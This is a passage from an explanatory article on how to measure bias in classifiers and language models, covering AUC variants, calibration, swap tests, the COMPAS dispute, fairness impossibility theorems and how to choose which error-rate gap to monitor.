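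Calibration is also easy to achieve with a bad score. The office could ignore the contents of the claims and give everyone in group A a score of 0.4 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, since those are their base rates. A threshold of 0.3 would then flag all of group A and none of group B. Calibration shows that scores match actual rates on average, but not that the model used the information it had about each person.

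### When harmless comments outrank abuse

Websites that moderate comments often rank them by score so that moderators read the worst first, and different sites choose different thresholds. A bias measure tied to one threshold is of limited use to them. The usual alternative is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means every positive case scores higher than every negative one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

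Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, adapted the AUC to compare groups. They worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments. In their tests a group consists of the comments that mention an identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim", and all other comments form the background. They calculate three versions:

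- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the identity.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the identity. A low value points to false positives for the identity.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the identity. A low value points to false negatives.

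Eight comments are enough to show why the cross-group versions matter.

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the identity | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Does not mention it | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.65 |

Among the comments that mention the identity, both toxic ones outrank both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The same holds within the background, and the BNSP AUC is also 1. But when each toxic background comment is paired with each harmless comment that mentions the identity, only one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.65 against 0.60), so the BPSN AUC is 0.25. No single threshold works for everybody. At 0.45 the site catches all the abuse but also removes both harmless comments about the identity. At 0.75 it keeps those two but leaves up both toxic comments in the background. BPSN AUC measures the kind of failure in which the site removes a friendly post that mentions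 being gay but leaves insults up.

The early version of Perspective had this problem. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 short sentences built from templates and 50 identity terms, half of them toxic. For "homosexual" the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence containing the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. For "gay" the BPSN AUC was 0.57. Jigsaw then added harmless examples to the training data for terms that had appeared too often in toxic comments. In a later version the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay".

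The improvement was less convincing on real comments. The team paid people to label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and about 450,000 of those for the identities they mention. The later version did better on most identities in comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the new training data. The two versions differed little over comments of all lengths. Template sentences can expose a crude association with one word, but they are poor evidence that it has been fixed.

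A model can also raise its scores for a group without putting any comments in the wrong order. To catch this, Borkan and colleagues compare comments with the same label. Ignoring ties, their average equality gap is the probability that a comment from the subgroup outscores a background comment with the same label, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no shift. For harmless sentences with the word "black", the gap rose from 0.26 in the early version to 0.32 in the later one, although the BPSN AUC improved from 0.99 to 1.0. In the later version, harmless sentences with that word outscored other harmless sentences about 82% of the time. This does no damage if the threshold is above all harmless sentences, but a site with a low threshold would remove more of those with the word "black".

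These measures depend on the labels, and people who find the mere mention of an identity offensive will label harmless comments as toxic. The measures also depend only on how comments are ranked, so they can miss a group whose scores are much more spread out than everyone else's. A site eventually has to pick a threshold, and then the FPR and FNR in each group describe what happens to the site's users better than any AUC does.

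### Similar people and altered histories

Every measure so far compares groups on average. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they use only the predictions, labels and groups, and ignore which facts about a person led to the decision and why. They prove that two situations with different causes, which most people would judge differently, can produce identical statistics, so oblivious measures can't be used to distinguish them. They accept this limit because outsiders often can't access a model's inputs, and interpreting those inputs involves disputable assumptions.

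Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, starts from the claimant who says, "My neighbor filed the same claim and nobody checked hers." It requires a system to treat similar people similarly. For a system that flags case x with probability p(x), the condition is

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′),

where d is a number that expresses how different two cases are for the purpose at hand. If the benefits office decides that two claims with slightly different rents are 0.05 apart, their chances of a check may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary threshold usually breaks this rule. Claims that score 0.499 and 0.501 are nearly the same, but the classifier will never flag the first and will always flag the second. To comply, an office would have to let the chance of a check rise gradually with the score.

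Choosing d is difficult because somebody has to decide whether a missed appointment or a history of short-term jobs makes two claimants different, and people already disagree about such questions. Hardt and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason to prefer their own criteria. That is a fair practical point, though equalized odds avoids the question only by treating everyone with the same label as alike. Individual fairness also permits large gaps between groups whenever d puts their members far apart.

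Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares a person with an imagined version of the same person. The claimant's question is whether the office would have made the same decision if they had belonged to the other group all along. The condition is

P(h(X(b)) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(h(X(a)) = 1 | X = x, A = a).

X(a) stands for the person's features as a member of group a, and X(b) for the features the same person would have had as a member of group b. X(b) can differ from X(a) in many ways, because group membership may have affected where the person lives, what work they do and whether they own a home.

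The classifier that flags half of all claims with housing costs and a tenth of the others never receives the claimant's group, so changing the group on the form doesn't change the chance of a check. It can violate counterfactual fairness even though it treats identical claims identically. Suppose banks refused mortgages to many people in group A, who rent for that reason. Some of them would have owned homes if they had belonged to group B. They would then have had no housing costs to report, and their chance of a check would have been 10% instead of 50%.

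Whether that verdict is right depends on a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about which facts influence which others. Analysts can rarely tell from the data which model is correct. An analyst who thinks that members of group A rent by preference may build a different model from the same records and argue that the classifier should be allowed to use housing costs. Counterfactual fairness is therefore most useful for making people state their assumptions, and is hard to use as a metric to monitor from month to month.

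### Swapping a name, a dialect or an accent

A swap test is a much simpler experiment. The tester takes a case, changes one signal of group membership, runs both versions through the system and compares the results. The average effect over many cases is

average of [h(x′) − h(x)],

where x′ is the altered copy of x. For a model that gives scores, the scores take the place of h. The tester should also report how often the decision changes at all, since effects in opposite directions cancel out. If a new name turns 100 rejections out of 1,000 into acceptances and 100 acceptances into rejections, the average effect is zero, but the name decided the outcome for one applicant in five.

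Swap tests need no labels and no data about real people's group membership, and a developer can run them before releasing a system. They are especially popular for language models, which react to wording in ways that nobody designed. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on labeling texts, a task that researchers and content moderators now often give them. The two experiments produced more than four million judgments. In the experiment that used names, which covered 39 labeling tasks, 18 of the 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. If each model's direction were a coin toss, at least 18 of the 19 would lean this way about once in 26,000 tries. However, models that learned from much the same text are not independent, and the count shows the direction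 of the effect but not its size.

Dialect can reveal a person's background even when no name is given. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, of Dalhousie University in Canada, won a best paper award at a conference on AI ethics in October 2026 for a test of how language models judge writers by dialect. They adapted the "matched guise" method from the 1960s, in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 groups of sentences, with each group expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten language models with downloadable weights then judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor or roommate.

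The researchers measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable", rather than asking it for a decision. They collected over half a million scores and found that the models linked different dialects to different stereotypes. Abdullah explained to Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that this bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary tests of its finished answers won't catch it. Measuring these probabilities makes the method sensitive, but only a test of the decision itself can show whether a model that assigns "unstable" a slightly higher probability after a sentence in Pidgin will also reject the tenant.

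Using four varieties addresses a weakness in earlier work. Comparing Standard American English with African American Vernacular English changes both the race a reader is likely to infer and the prestige of the language, so it can't separate their effects. Comparing Nigerian Standard English with Nigerian Pidgin changes the prestige but not the race a reader is likely to infer.

Even so, Orji goes too far when she says that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". Matching the meaning rules out what the writer said as an explanation, but other features still change with the wording. A sentence in Pidgin may be shorter or less formal than its standard counterpart, and its spellings are rarer in the text models learn from. A model might react to any unfamiliar spelling. To test this, researchers could add a fifth version in casual, misspelled Standard American English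 and see how much of the effect it reproduces. Speakers of each dialect would also need to confirm that the four versions have the same meaning and tone.

Names have the same problem. A first name can suggest a person's age, religion and social class as well as their race, and some names are rarer than others. A test that replaces one name with another measures the combined effect of all these differences. Using many names for each group, matched as far as possible for class and age, reduces the problem. How much the problem matters depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants to know whether applicants called Lakisha get worse results than applicants called Emily can use the combined effect, because that is what those applicants experience. But if a researcher wants to claim that race caused the difference, they need to rule out the other signals.

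Accents are harder still to isolate, because recordings differ in other ways too. One approach is to use real speakers. *VIBE* (2026) tested audio language models, which take speech as input, on two collections of recordings. In one, everybody reads the same paragraph. The other has only 24 speakers, who each read a larger and more varied set of sentences. The models ranked similarly for bias on both (the rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 means the same order), so the results do not depend on one text or one set of accents. But real speakers also differ in pitch, pace and microphone, and the smaller collection has only a few voices for each accent.

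Computer-generated speech gives the tester more control. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) relied mostly on it, then checked the results with cloned voices and found closely matching patterns. In the same study, playing speech at 0.75 or 1.25 times its normal speed affected the models noticeably more than halving the volume or raising it by half. An accent test in which one group of speakers talks more slowly may therefore partly measure speed. The study's main conclusions held under these changes, which suggests that speed did not fully explain its results. Other accent tests should still match speaking speed across groups or report it.

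A result for one task may also not hold for another. On the smaller collection of recordings, *VIBE* found that accents shifted the models' answers most when the task was to give advice (an average of 8.25 on its index) and least when it was to review a candidate (1.97). The second figure could give some reassurance to an employer, but not to a company that runs an advice line. A system that passes every swap test may still treat groups very differently because of facts that nobody swapped, as the housing-costs classifier does.

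### Inputs and uses

The table lists what an analyst needs for each metric, in addition to the system's decisions or scores. Selection-rate measures are included for comparison.

| Metric | What must be equal | Inputs needed | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, impact ratio | Selection rates | Groups | Hiring audits, or a first check before any labels exist |
| FPR gap | Wrong flags among negative cases | Groups, labels for flagged and unflagged cases | Fraud checks and other flags that burden people |
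| FNR gap | Misses among positive cases | Groups, labels for flagged and unflagged cases | Medical screening and other flags that bring help |
| Equal opportunity | Chance of the good outcome among those who deserve it | Groups, labels for everyone who deserves it | Lending, admissions |
| Equalized odds | Both FPR and FNR | Groups, labels for flagged and unflagged cases | Decisions in which both mistakes matter about equally |
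| Accuracy gap | Share of right decisions | Groups, labels for all kinds of cases | Products that should work equally well for everyone |
| Share of group wrongly flagged | Wrong flags among all members | Groups, labels for flagged cases, group sizes | Estimating the total burden on a community |
| Predictive parity | Share of flags that are right | Groups, labels for flagged cases | Checking whether staff can rely on flags equally |
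| Calibration within groups | Share of positive cases at each score | Groups, scores, labels across the range of scores | Risk scores that staff read as probabilities |
| Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC | Order of positive and negative cases | Groups, scores, labels | Comment moderation, or comparing models before choosing a threshold |
| Individual fairness | Treatment of similar cases | Case details, an agreed measure of similarity | Reviewing complaints about inconsistent treatment |
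| Counterfactual fairness | Decision for the same person in another group | Case details, groups, a causal model | Examining whether an input passes on past discrimination |
| Swap test | Result before and after a change to one signal | Matched pairs of inputs, access to the system | Testing language and speech models before release |

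## Why the metrics conflict

When two groups have different base rates, closing one of these gaps usually opens another. This became widely known in 2016 through a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

Officials in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests in the two years after each score. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two people, each accused of stealing goods worth a little over $80. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record, scored 8 and faced no new charges in the next two years. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had already served five years for armed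 robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 and later broke into a warehouse.

Two anecdotes can't establish a pattern, so ProPublica also compared error rates. The table uses the counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
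| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company, since renamed Equivant, objects that ProPublica's statistics "did not take into account the different base rates". Both sides had calculated their preferred metrics correctly, and ProPublica had itself reported similar PPVs for the two groups, 63% and 59%.

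Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried every possible cut-off on the same data. The PPVs were about equal at all cut-offs of 4 or higher, while the error rates were unequal at every one.

ProPublica made a mistake in preparing the data that inflated the share of reoffenders. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the overall reoffending rate should have been 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The rates of 51% and 39% are therefore probably too high. Correcting the mistake lowers the PPVs but hardly changes the FPR or FNR, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

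### Why the rates can't all match

Chouldechova explained the dispute with a short piece of algebra. A group of n cases with base rate p contains pn positive cases, and the classifier flags (1 − FNR)pn of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the group's (1 − p)n negative cases gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

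In the hypothetical benefits office, this comes to 0.40/0.60 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.75 = 16.7% for group A and 0.20/0.80 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.75 = 6.25% for group B. The second and third factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the base rates. Base rates also account for most of the gap in Broward County. If Black defendants had reoffended at the white rate of 39%, with their own PPV and FNR unchanged, their FPR would have been about 27% instead of 45%.

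Suppose the office insists on equal FPRs. The identity determines what else has to change.

| | FPR (A / B) | FNR (A / B) | PPV (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office today | 16.7% / 6.25% | 25% / 25% | 75% / 75% |
| Cut A's false flags from 100 to about 38 | 6.25% / 6.25% | 25% / 25% | 89% / 75% |
| Raise B's false flags from 50 to about 133 | 16.7% / 16.7% | 25% / 25% | 75% / 53% |
| Drop five in eight of A's flags at random | 6.25% / 6.25% | 72% / 25% | 75% / 75% |

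Cutting group A's false flags is clearly the best of these changes, but the office can't do it just by moving a threshold. It needs new evidence to separate about 62 correct claims from the wrong ones it now flags with them. Even then, a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B. Raising group B's false flags requires no new evidence, but almost half of that group's flags would be mistaken. Dropping group A's flags at random keeps every flag equally reliable, but the office would miss 72% of that group's wrong claims.

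The office could avoid the conflict if the base rates were equal or the classifier were perfect. Summaries of the result often omit a narrower exception, a classifier whose flags are never wrong. Its PPV is 100% and its FPR is zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of positive cases in each.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds too, because selection rates depend on base rates even when error rates are equal. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows in a new way that both criteria can hold only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random, meaning that it flags positive and negative cases at the same rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) covers every finite checklist of criteria and reproduces the known conflicts as the checklist grows.

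### The same conflict in scores

A tool that only reports scores has no FPR until someone chooses a threshold, so its designers might hope to avoid the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that they can't. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- Positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
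- Negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The proof is brief. Let x be the average score of positive cases and y the average score of negative cases, each the same in both groups. When a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, because at every score r a share r of the cases is positive. A group with base rate p therefore satisfies

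px + (1 − p)y = p, or equivalently (1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

If x is less than 1, then y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ, so x must be 1, which makes y zero. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive case must then score 1 and every negative case 0, so prediction is perfect.

The office's three-score model, which was perfectly calibrated in both groups, illustrates the theorem. Its scores for correct claims average 0.18 in group A and 0.135 in group B, and its scores for wrong claims average 0.73 and 0.46. On average, an honest claimant therefore gets a somewhat higher score in group A than in group B, and a wrong claim looks much less suspicious in group B.

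Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the predictions are close to perfect. The theorem applies no matter who or what produces the scores, so an office that replaced its model with experienced caseworkers estimating the same probabilities would face the same conflict.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated how large the conflict is. Their result applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the groups' differences in calibration and in average scores, giving more weight to differences that involve many people and a good mix of both groups. The total always equals

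(mean squared error) × (group A's share of positive cases − group A's share of negative cases).

They call this product the "total unfairness budget". For the three-score model, the mean squared error is 0.108. Group A accounts for 66.7% of the wrong claims and 42.9% of the correct ones, a difference of 0.238, so the budget is 0.108 × 0.238, or about 0.026. The gap in average scores among wrong claims accounts for 0.018 of this, and the gap among correct claims accounts for the remaining 0.008. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness between these gaps, while a more accurate model has a smaller budget. Because a difference against group A can cancel a difference against group B in the sum, a small total does not guarantee small gaps.

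### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think the theorems mainly show conflicts between poor definitions of fairness. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody, set by weighing the benefits of a decision against its harms. If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as detaining a person does harm, a judge should detain people whose risk is at least 25%.

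Error rates will generally still differ between groups. If the benefits office flags every claim that the three-score model scores above 0.5, it treats claims with the same score identically. Yet the FPR is 13.0% in group A and 6.6% in group B, and the FNR is 14.5% in group A and 41.5% in group B. The rates differ because group A has many more claims at 0.9 and group B has more at 0.1.

A double standard would show up among cases close to the decision threshold, but error rates also average over cases far from it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging Black people with minor drug offenses. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so judges release them. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the group now includes more people whom judges rightly release. Yet the policy has harmed Black people,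 and the decisions for earlier defendants have not changed.

They also calculated what equal FPRs would require in Broward County, this time for violent reoffending. Police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offenses. Starting from a common threshold of 25%, the least harmful way to equalize the FPRs is to detain white defendants whose risk is above 17% and Black defendants whose risk is above 31%. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but its argument that white defendants would face an overly strict threshold only works this way.) Judges would then detain some white defendants who posed less risk than Black defendants they released. Since most victims of violence know their attacker, the Black community would suffer much of the harm from the extra releases.

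Hardt and colleagues argued that error-rate criteria reward developers for collecting better data on the group with more errors. In Broward County, however, the predictions were about equally good for both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants, the FPRs became equal only once the AUC had fallen to 0.57, little better than chance. This is a strong objection to using the FPR alone but a weaker one to equalized odds, because blurring the scores also causes the tool to miss more people who reoffend.

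A gap in error rates is therefore poor evidence of a double standard, but it can still do harm, since honest claimants in group A go through more checks. A single threshold is also only as fair as the scores behind it, and even a calibrated score can ignore relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by zip code and so turns away creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. They also acknowledge that the approach assumes that labels are accurate and that mistakes are equally harmful to everyone. If detention does more damage in one community than another, different thresholds may be justified.

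A common threshold can also violate predictive parity, as it did for the three-score model. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) presents a way to restore predictive parity when making decisions from calibrated scores. If the scores are off by at most three percentage points, the remaining PPV gap is at most six points. The method does not resolve the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates.

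Limited evidence suggests that people share the intuition behind infra-marginality. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to rate hypothetical cancer-prediction models. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about group differences. When they learned that models trained separately on each race differed in accuracy, they often rated a joint model that preserved the difference as fairer. But the researchers recruited through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data-science groups, and patients of the race for which the model is less accurate might answer differently.

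### Putting the worse mistake first

Another response is to decide which type of error does the most harm and equalize its rate across groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. It recommends calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold.

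Chouldechova shows how a gap in false positive rates (FPR) can lead to a gap in punishment. Suppose judges add one year to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk COMPAS score. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then get more added time on average than white defendants, and the difference would be one year times the FPR gap. With ProPublica's figures, that is 0.214 years, or about 78 days. If the score were instead used to offer drug treatment or job training, Black defendants in this group would be offered help more often.

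*Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a calibrated model that flags struggling students so that colleges can offer them help. Its FPR was 33.9% for students under 25 and 61.9% for those over 35. The higher rate does older students little harm, even though it looks like bias against them, because a false positive only brings an unneeded offer of advice. Younger students had more reason to complain, since the model missed 11.7% of those who were struggling, compared with 5.5% of the older ones. Both comparisons have limited practical value, because the model flagged 72% of the younger students and 89% of the older ones, while advisers could handle only 8% to 25%. A college would therefore need a much higher threshold, which would change the gaps.

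People can disagree about which mistake is worse even when they agree on the facts. In criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Someone who accepts those estimates may prioritize future victims, while a defense lawyer will care most about clients who would not have reoffended. Amsterdam had to make a similar choice for its own welfare model.

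An organization can also choose the right metric but equalize it by treating the better-off group worse, as Hardt and colleagues' random repair would in the benefits office. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, lowering one group's threshold raises its FPR to 26.9%, level with the other group's. If judges detain everyone who is flagged, they would then detain more people who would not have offended. An organization that prioritizes false positives should therefore also check that the total number of them falls.

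### Accepting small gaps

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few organizations need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) found that a classifier could generally keep the groups' FPRs, FNRs and PPVs each within five percentage points of each other when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by up to 20.

The researchers also tested real data from five sources, including school exams in Ukraine and loans in Taiwan. In each test, they looked for a set of cases that an organization could select with 30% mistakes while keeping all three metrics nearly equal. Such a set existed for all but three of the 32 combinations of a task and a characteristic such as sex or race.

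The size of the base-rate gap did not fully determine whether a solution existed. In a task about commuting times, base rates by race ranged from 49% to 69%, and solutions existed as long as the organization selected between 5% and 55% of cases. In a task about a German exam, the gap was slightly smaller, with rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, but there was no solution. Chouldechova's identity explains the difference, because it depends on the odds p/(1 − p). With equal PPVs and FNRs, base rates of 50% and 40% make one group's FPR 1.5 times the other's, while base rates of 20% and 10% make it 2.25 times the other's.

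The benefits office, with its 20-point gap, can just meet the five-point tolerance. Suppose it becomes more selective and flags 324 claims in group A, of which 260 are wrong, and 186 in group B, of which 140 are wrong. The PPVs are then 80.2% and 75.3%, the FNRs 35% and 30%, and the FPRs 10.7% and 5.75%. All three gaps are within five points, but an honest claimant in group A is still 1.9 times as likely to face a needless check as one in group B. A tolerance in percentage points can look strict and still allow a large ratio when the rates are low.

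Applied to COMPAS with the white defendants' rates unchanged, the same calculation would allow an FPR of 28%, an FNR of 53% and a PPV of 64% for Black defendants, each within five points of the white figure. Unequal base rates therefore made some gap unavoidable in Broward County, but not gaps of 20 points. With the smaller gaps, however, COMPAS would have missed 53% of the Black defendants who reoffended instead of 28%, and courts might reasonably reject that tradeoff.

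Bell and colleagues demonstrated less than their title suggests. They chose their sets of cases already knowing the correct labels, which shows that a solution is mathematically possible. But a model has to choose before anyone knows the labels, and they leave open how to find a model that achieves such a solution. Their analysis also shows that dividing people more finely, for instance by race and sex together, tends to widen the differences in base rates and leave fewer solutions.

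*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that takes an existing model's scores and moves some cases into higher or lower score bins, with different probabilities for each group. It searches for the smallest changes that keep demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity within chosen tolerances. In the paper's experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance. However, the moves are partly random, so two people from the same group with the same original score can end up with different final scores, and an organization using the method would have to explain this to them.

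### How often the conflict binds

Recent findings are mixed. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) interpret experiments by Bell and colleagues and others as evidence that the trade-offs are smaller in practice than the theorems suggest. They recommend keeping several conflicting metrics and setting an acceptable range for each, because different metrics reflect different people's ideas of fairness. Reporting several metrics takes little effort and makes a bad result harder to hide, but someone still has to decide what to do when a change improves one metric and pushes another out of range.

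Elzayn and Goldin's experiments are less encouraging. On standard research datasets, many fairness adjustments mostly replaced one violation with another, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total violation. This is compatible with Bell and colleagues' results, because an accurate model can keep several gaps small enough to fit within a tolerance, but adjusting a weak model after it is built does not make it accurate.

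Adjustments can also worsen the disparities they are meant to reduce. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a common tool that sets separate thresholds for each group to eight tasks, including lending, health care and law school admissions. The tool narrowed the disparity in 9 of 14 combinations of a model and a task where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points. It widened the disparity in three of the four combinations where they had differed by less than five points. Four combinations are very few, but the result is a reason not to adjust a system whose gaps are already small.

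All these studies take the base rates as given. Some researchers resample their training data until the base rates match, which removes the conflict from the data but not from the population. Narla cites an experiment on hiring data in which resampling appeared to produce parity, but a more realistic test still found a disparity of about 10%. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that when people change their behavior in response to the classifier, a suitable rule can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even if the groups face quite different circumstances. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect classifier that sometimes flags people wrongly can achieve both only if the rule makes the base rates equal. In the benefits office, that would mean changing the form, the advice or the penalties until claimants in both groups made mistakes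 equally often.

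## Choosing which gap to watch and how much to accept

An organization that can't equalize every metric has to decide which gap matters most for the decision it is making, and how large a gap it will accept. If it decides after seeing the results, it can pick whichever metric looks best. Working in this order makes that harder:

1. Name the decision and what happens to a person the classifier flags.
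2. Work out who bears the cost of a wrong flag and who bears the cost of a missed case.
3. Choose a primary metric that measures the worse harm, and secondary metrics to publish beside it.
4. Before running the test, fix the largest acceptable gap and what will happen if the classifier exceeds it.

### When a flag hurts and when it helps

*Aequitas* (2018), the paper behind a toolkit for auditing classifiers, bases the choice of metrics on whether a decision is punitive or assistive. If it is punitive, wrong flags cause the harm, so an auditor should compare false positive rates (FPR) and false discovery rates. If it is assistive, the harm falls on people the classifier misses, so the auditor should compare false negative rates (FNR) and false omission rates (the share of unflagged cases whose label is positive). *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the same rule to classifiers built on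 language models.

Under this rule, the verdict on the hypothetical benefits office can change with what the office does after a flag, even if the classifier flags the same people. If a flag starts an investigation, the FPR matters most, and it is 16.7% in group A and 6.25% in group B. If instead a caseworker phones everyone flagged and corrects any mistake before it turns into a debt, the claimants the classifier misses are worse off than those it flags needlessly. The FNR then matters most, and it is 25% in both groups.

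The rule still leaves two metrics for each kind of decision, and in this office the two show different gaps between the groups. The false discovery rate is 25% in both groups, although the FPRs are far apart. The false omission rate is 16.7% in group A (100 of 600 unflagged claims) and 6.25% in group B (50 of 800), although the FNRs are equal. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) illustrate the choice by distinguishing the share of prisoners who are innocent from the share of innocent people who are in prison. An innocent person worried about going to prison cares about the second number, which corresponds to the FPR. By the same reasoning, someone who needs help cares about the FNR. The other two rates are better as secondary metrics, since staff can use them to judge how far to trust a flag or its absence.

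Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe an assistive system they developed with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. A unit there wanted to prepare social-service plans for people likely to return on a new misdemeanor case, so it could offer them services instead of ordinary sentencing. The researchers assumed the unit could prepare about 150 plans. Their models ranked people by the risk of a new case or jail booking within six months, and typically 70% to 80% of the top 150 did return.

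With so few places, even a very good model misses almost everyone, and FNRs become hard to compare. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) recommends comparing recall, which is one minus the FNR. Suppose 1,000 people in one group and 750 in another will return, and the list includes 80 from the first group and 30 from the second. The FNRs, 92% and 96%, look similar, but recall is 8% and 4%, so among people who will return, those in the first group are twice as likely to get a plan.

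A list is assistive only as long as its users use it to offer help. Police could use the same 150 names to decide whom to watch, and Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge the danger of giving the system to the wrong agency. They also say the program should regularly test their assumption that being on the list helps people. Needless offers of help also do harm. *Fairness Theatre* points out that in student advising, they use up places that struggling students needed and may stigmatize the students who receive them.

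*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects equal FPRs as a measure of fairness and would reserve the word "bias" for miscalibrated scores and inappropriate thresholds. Where a high score brings a benefit, equalizing the FPR can mean setting a stricter threshold for a disadvantaged group, so fewer of its members benefit. This is a good reason not to adjust a system automatically until the rates match, but a weaker reason to stop monitoring the FPR, because an unequal risk of needless investigation is worth knowing about even if the best response is to leave the thresholds unchanged.

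### Setting the limit in advance

Meta accepted numerical limits in a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over discrimination in its delivery of housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. For each ad, Meta compares each group's share of the ad's impressions (the times it was shown) with the group's share of all ad impressions among users eligible to see that ad. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each account for 50% of all impressions among eligible users, but the ad's impressions split 40% to 60%, the variance is (10 + 10)/2, or 10%. Of the ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a variance by sex of 10% or less, and 81.0% must have a variance by estimated race of 10% or less.

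Such precise limits leave little room to dispute whether Meta has met them, but they can still be based on the wrong measure. Meta can reduce the variance by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women, because the settlement counts impressions and not people. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much toward the target as one with a million. The outside reviewer checks the arithmetic using data that Meta supplies and has little ability to verify it.

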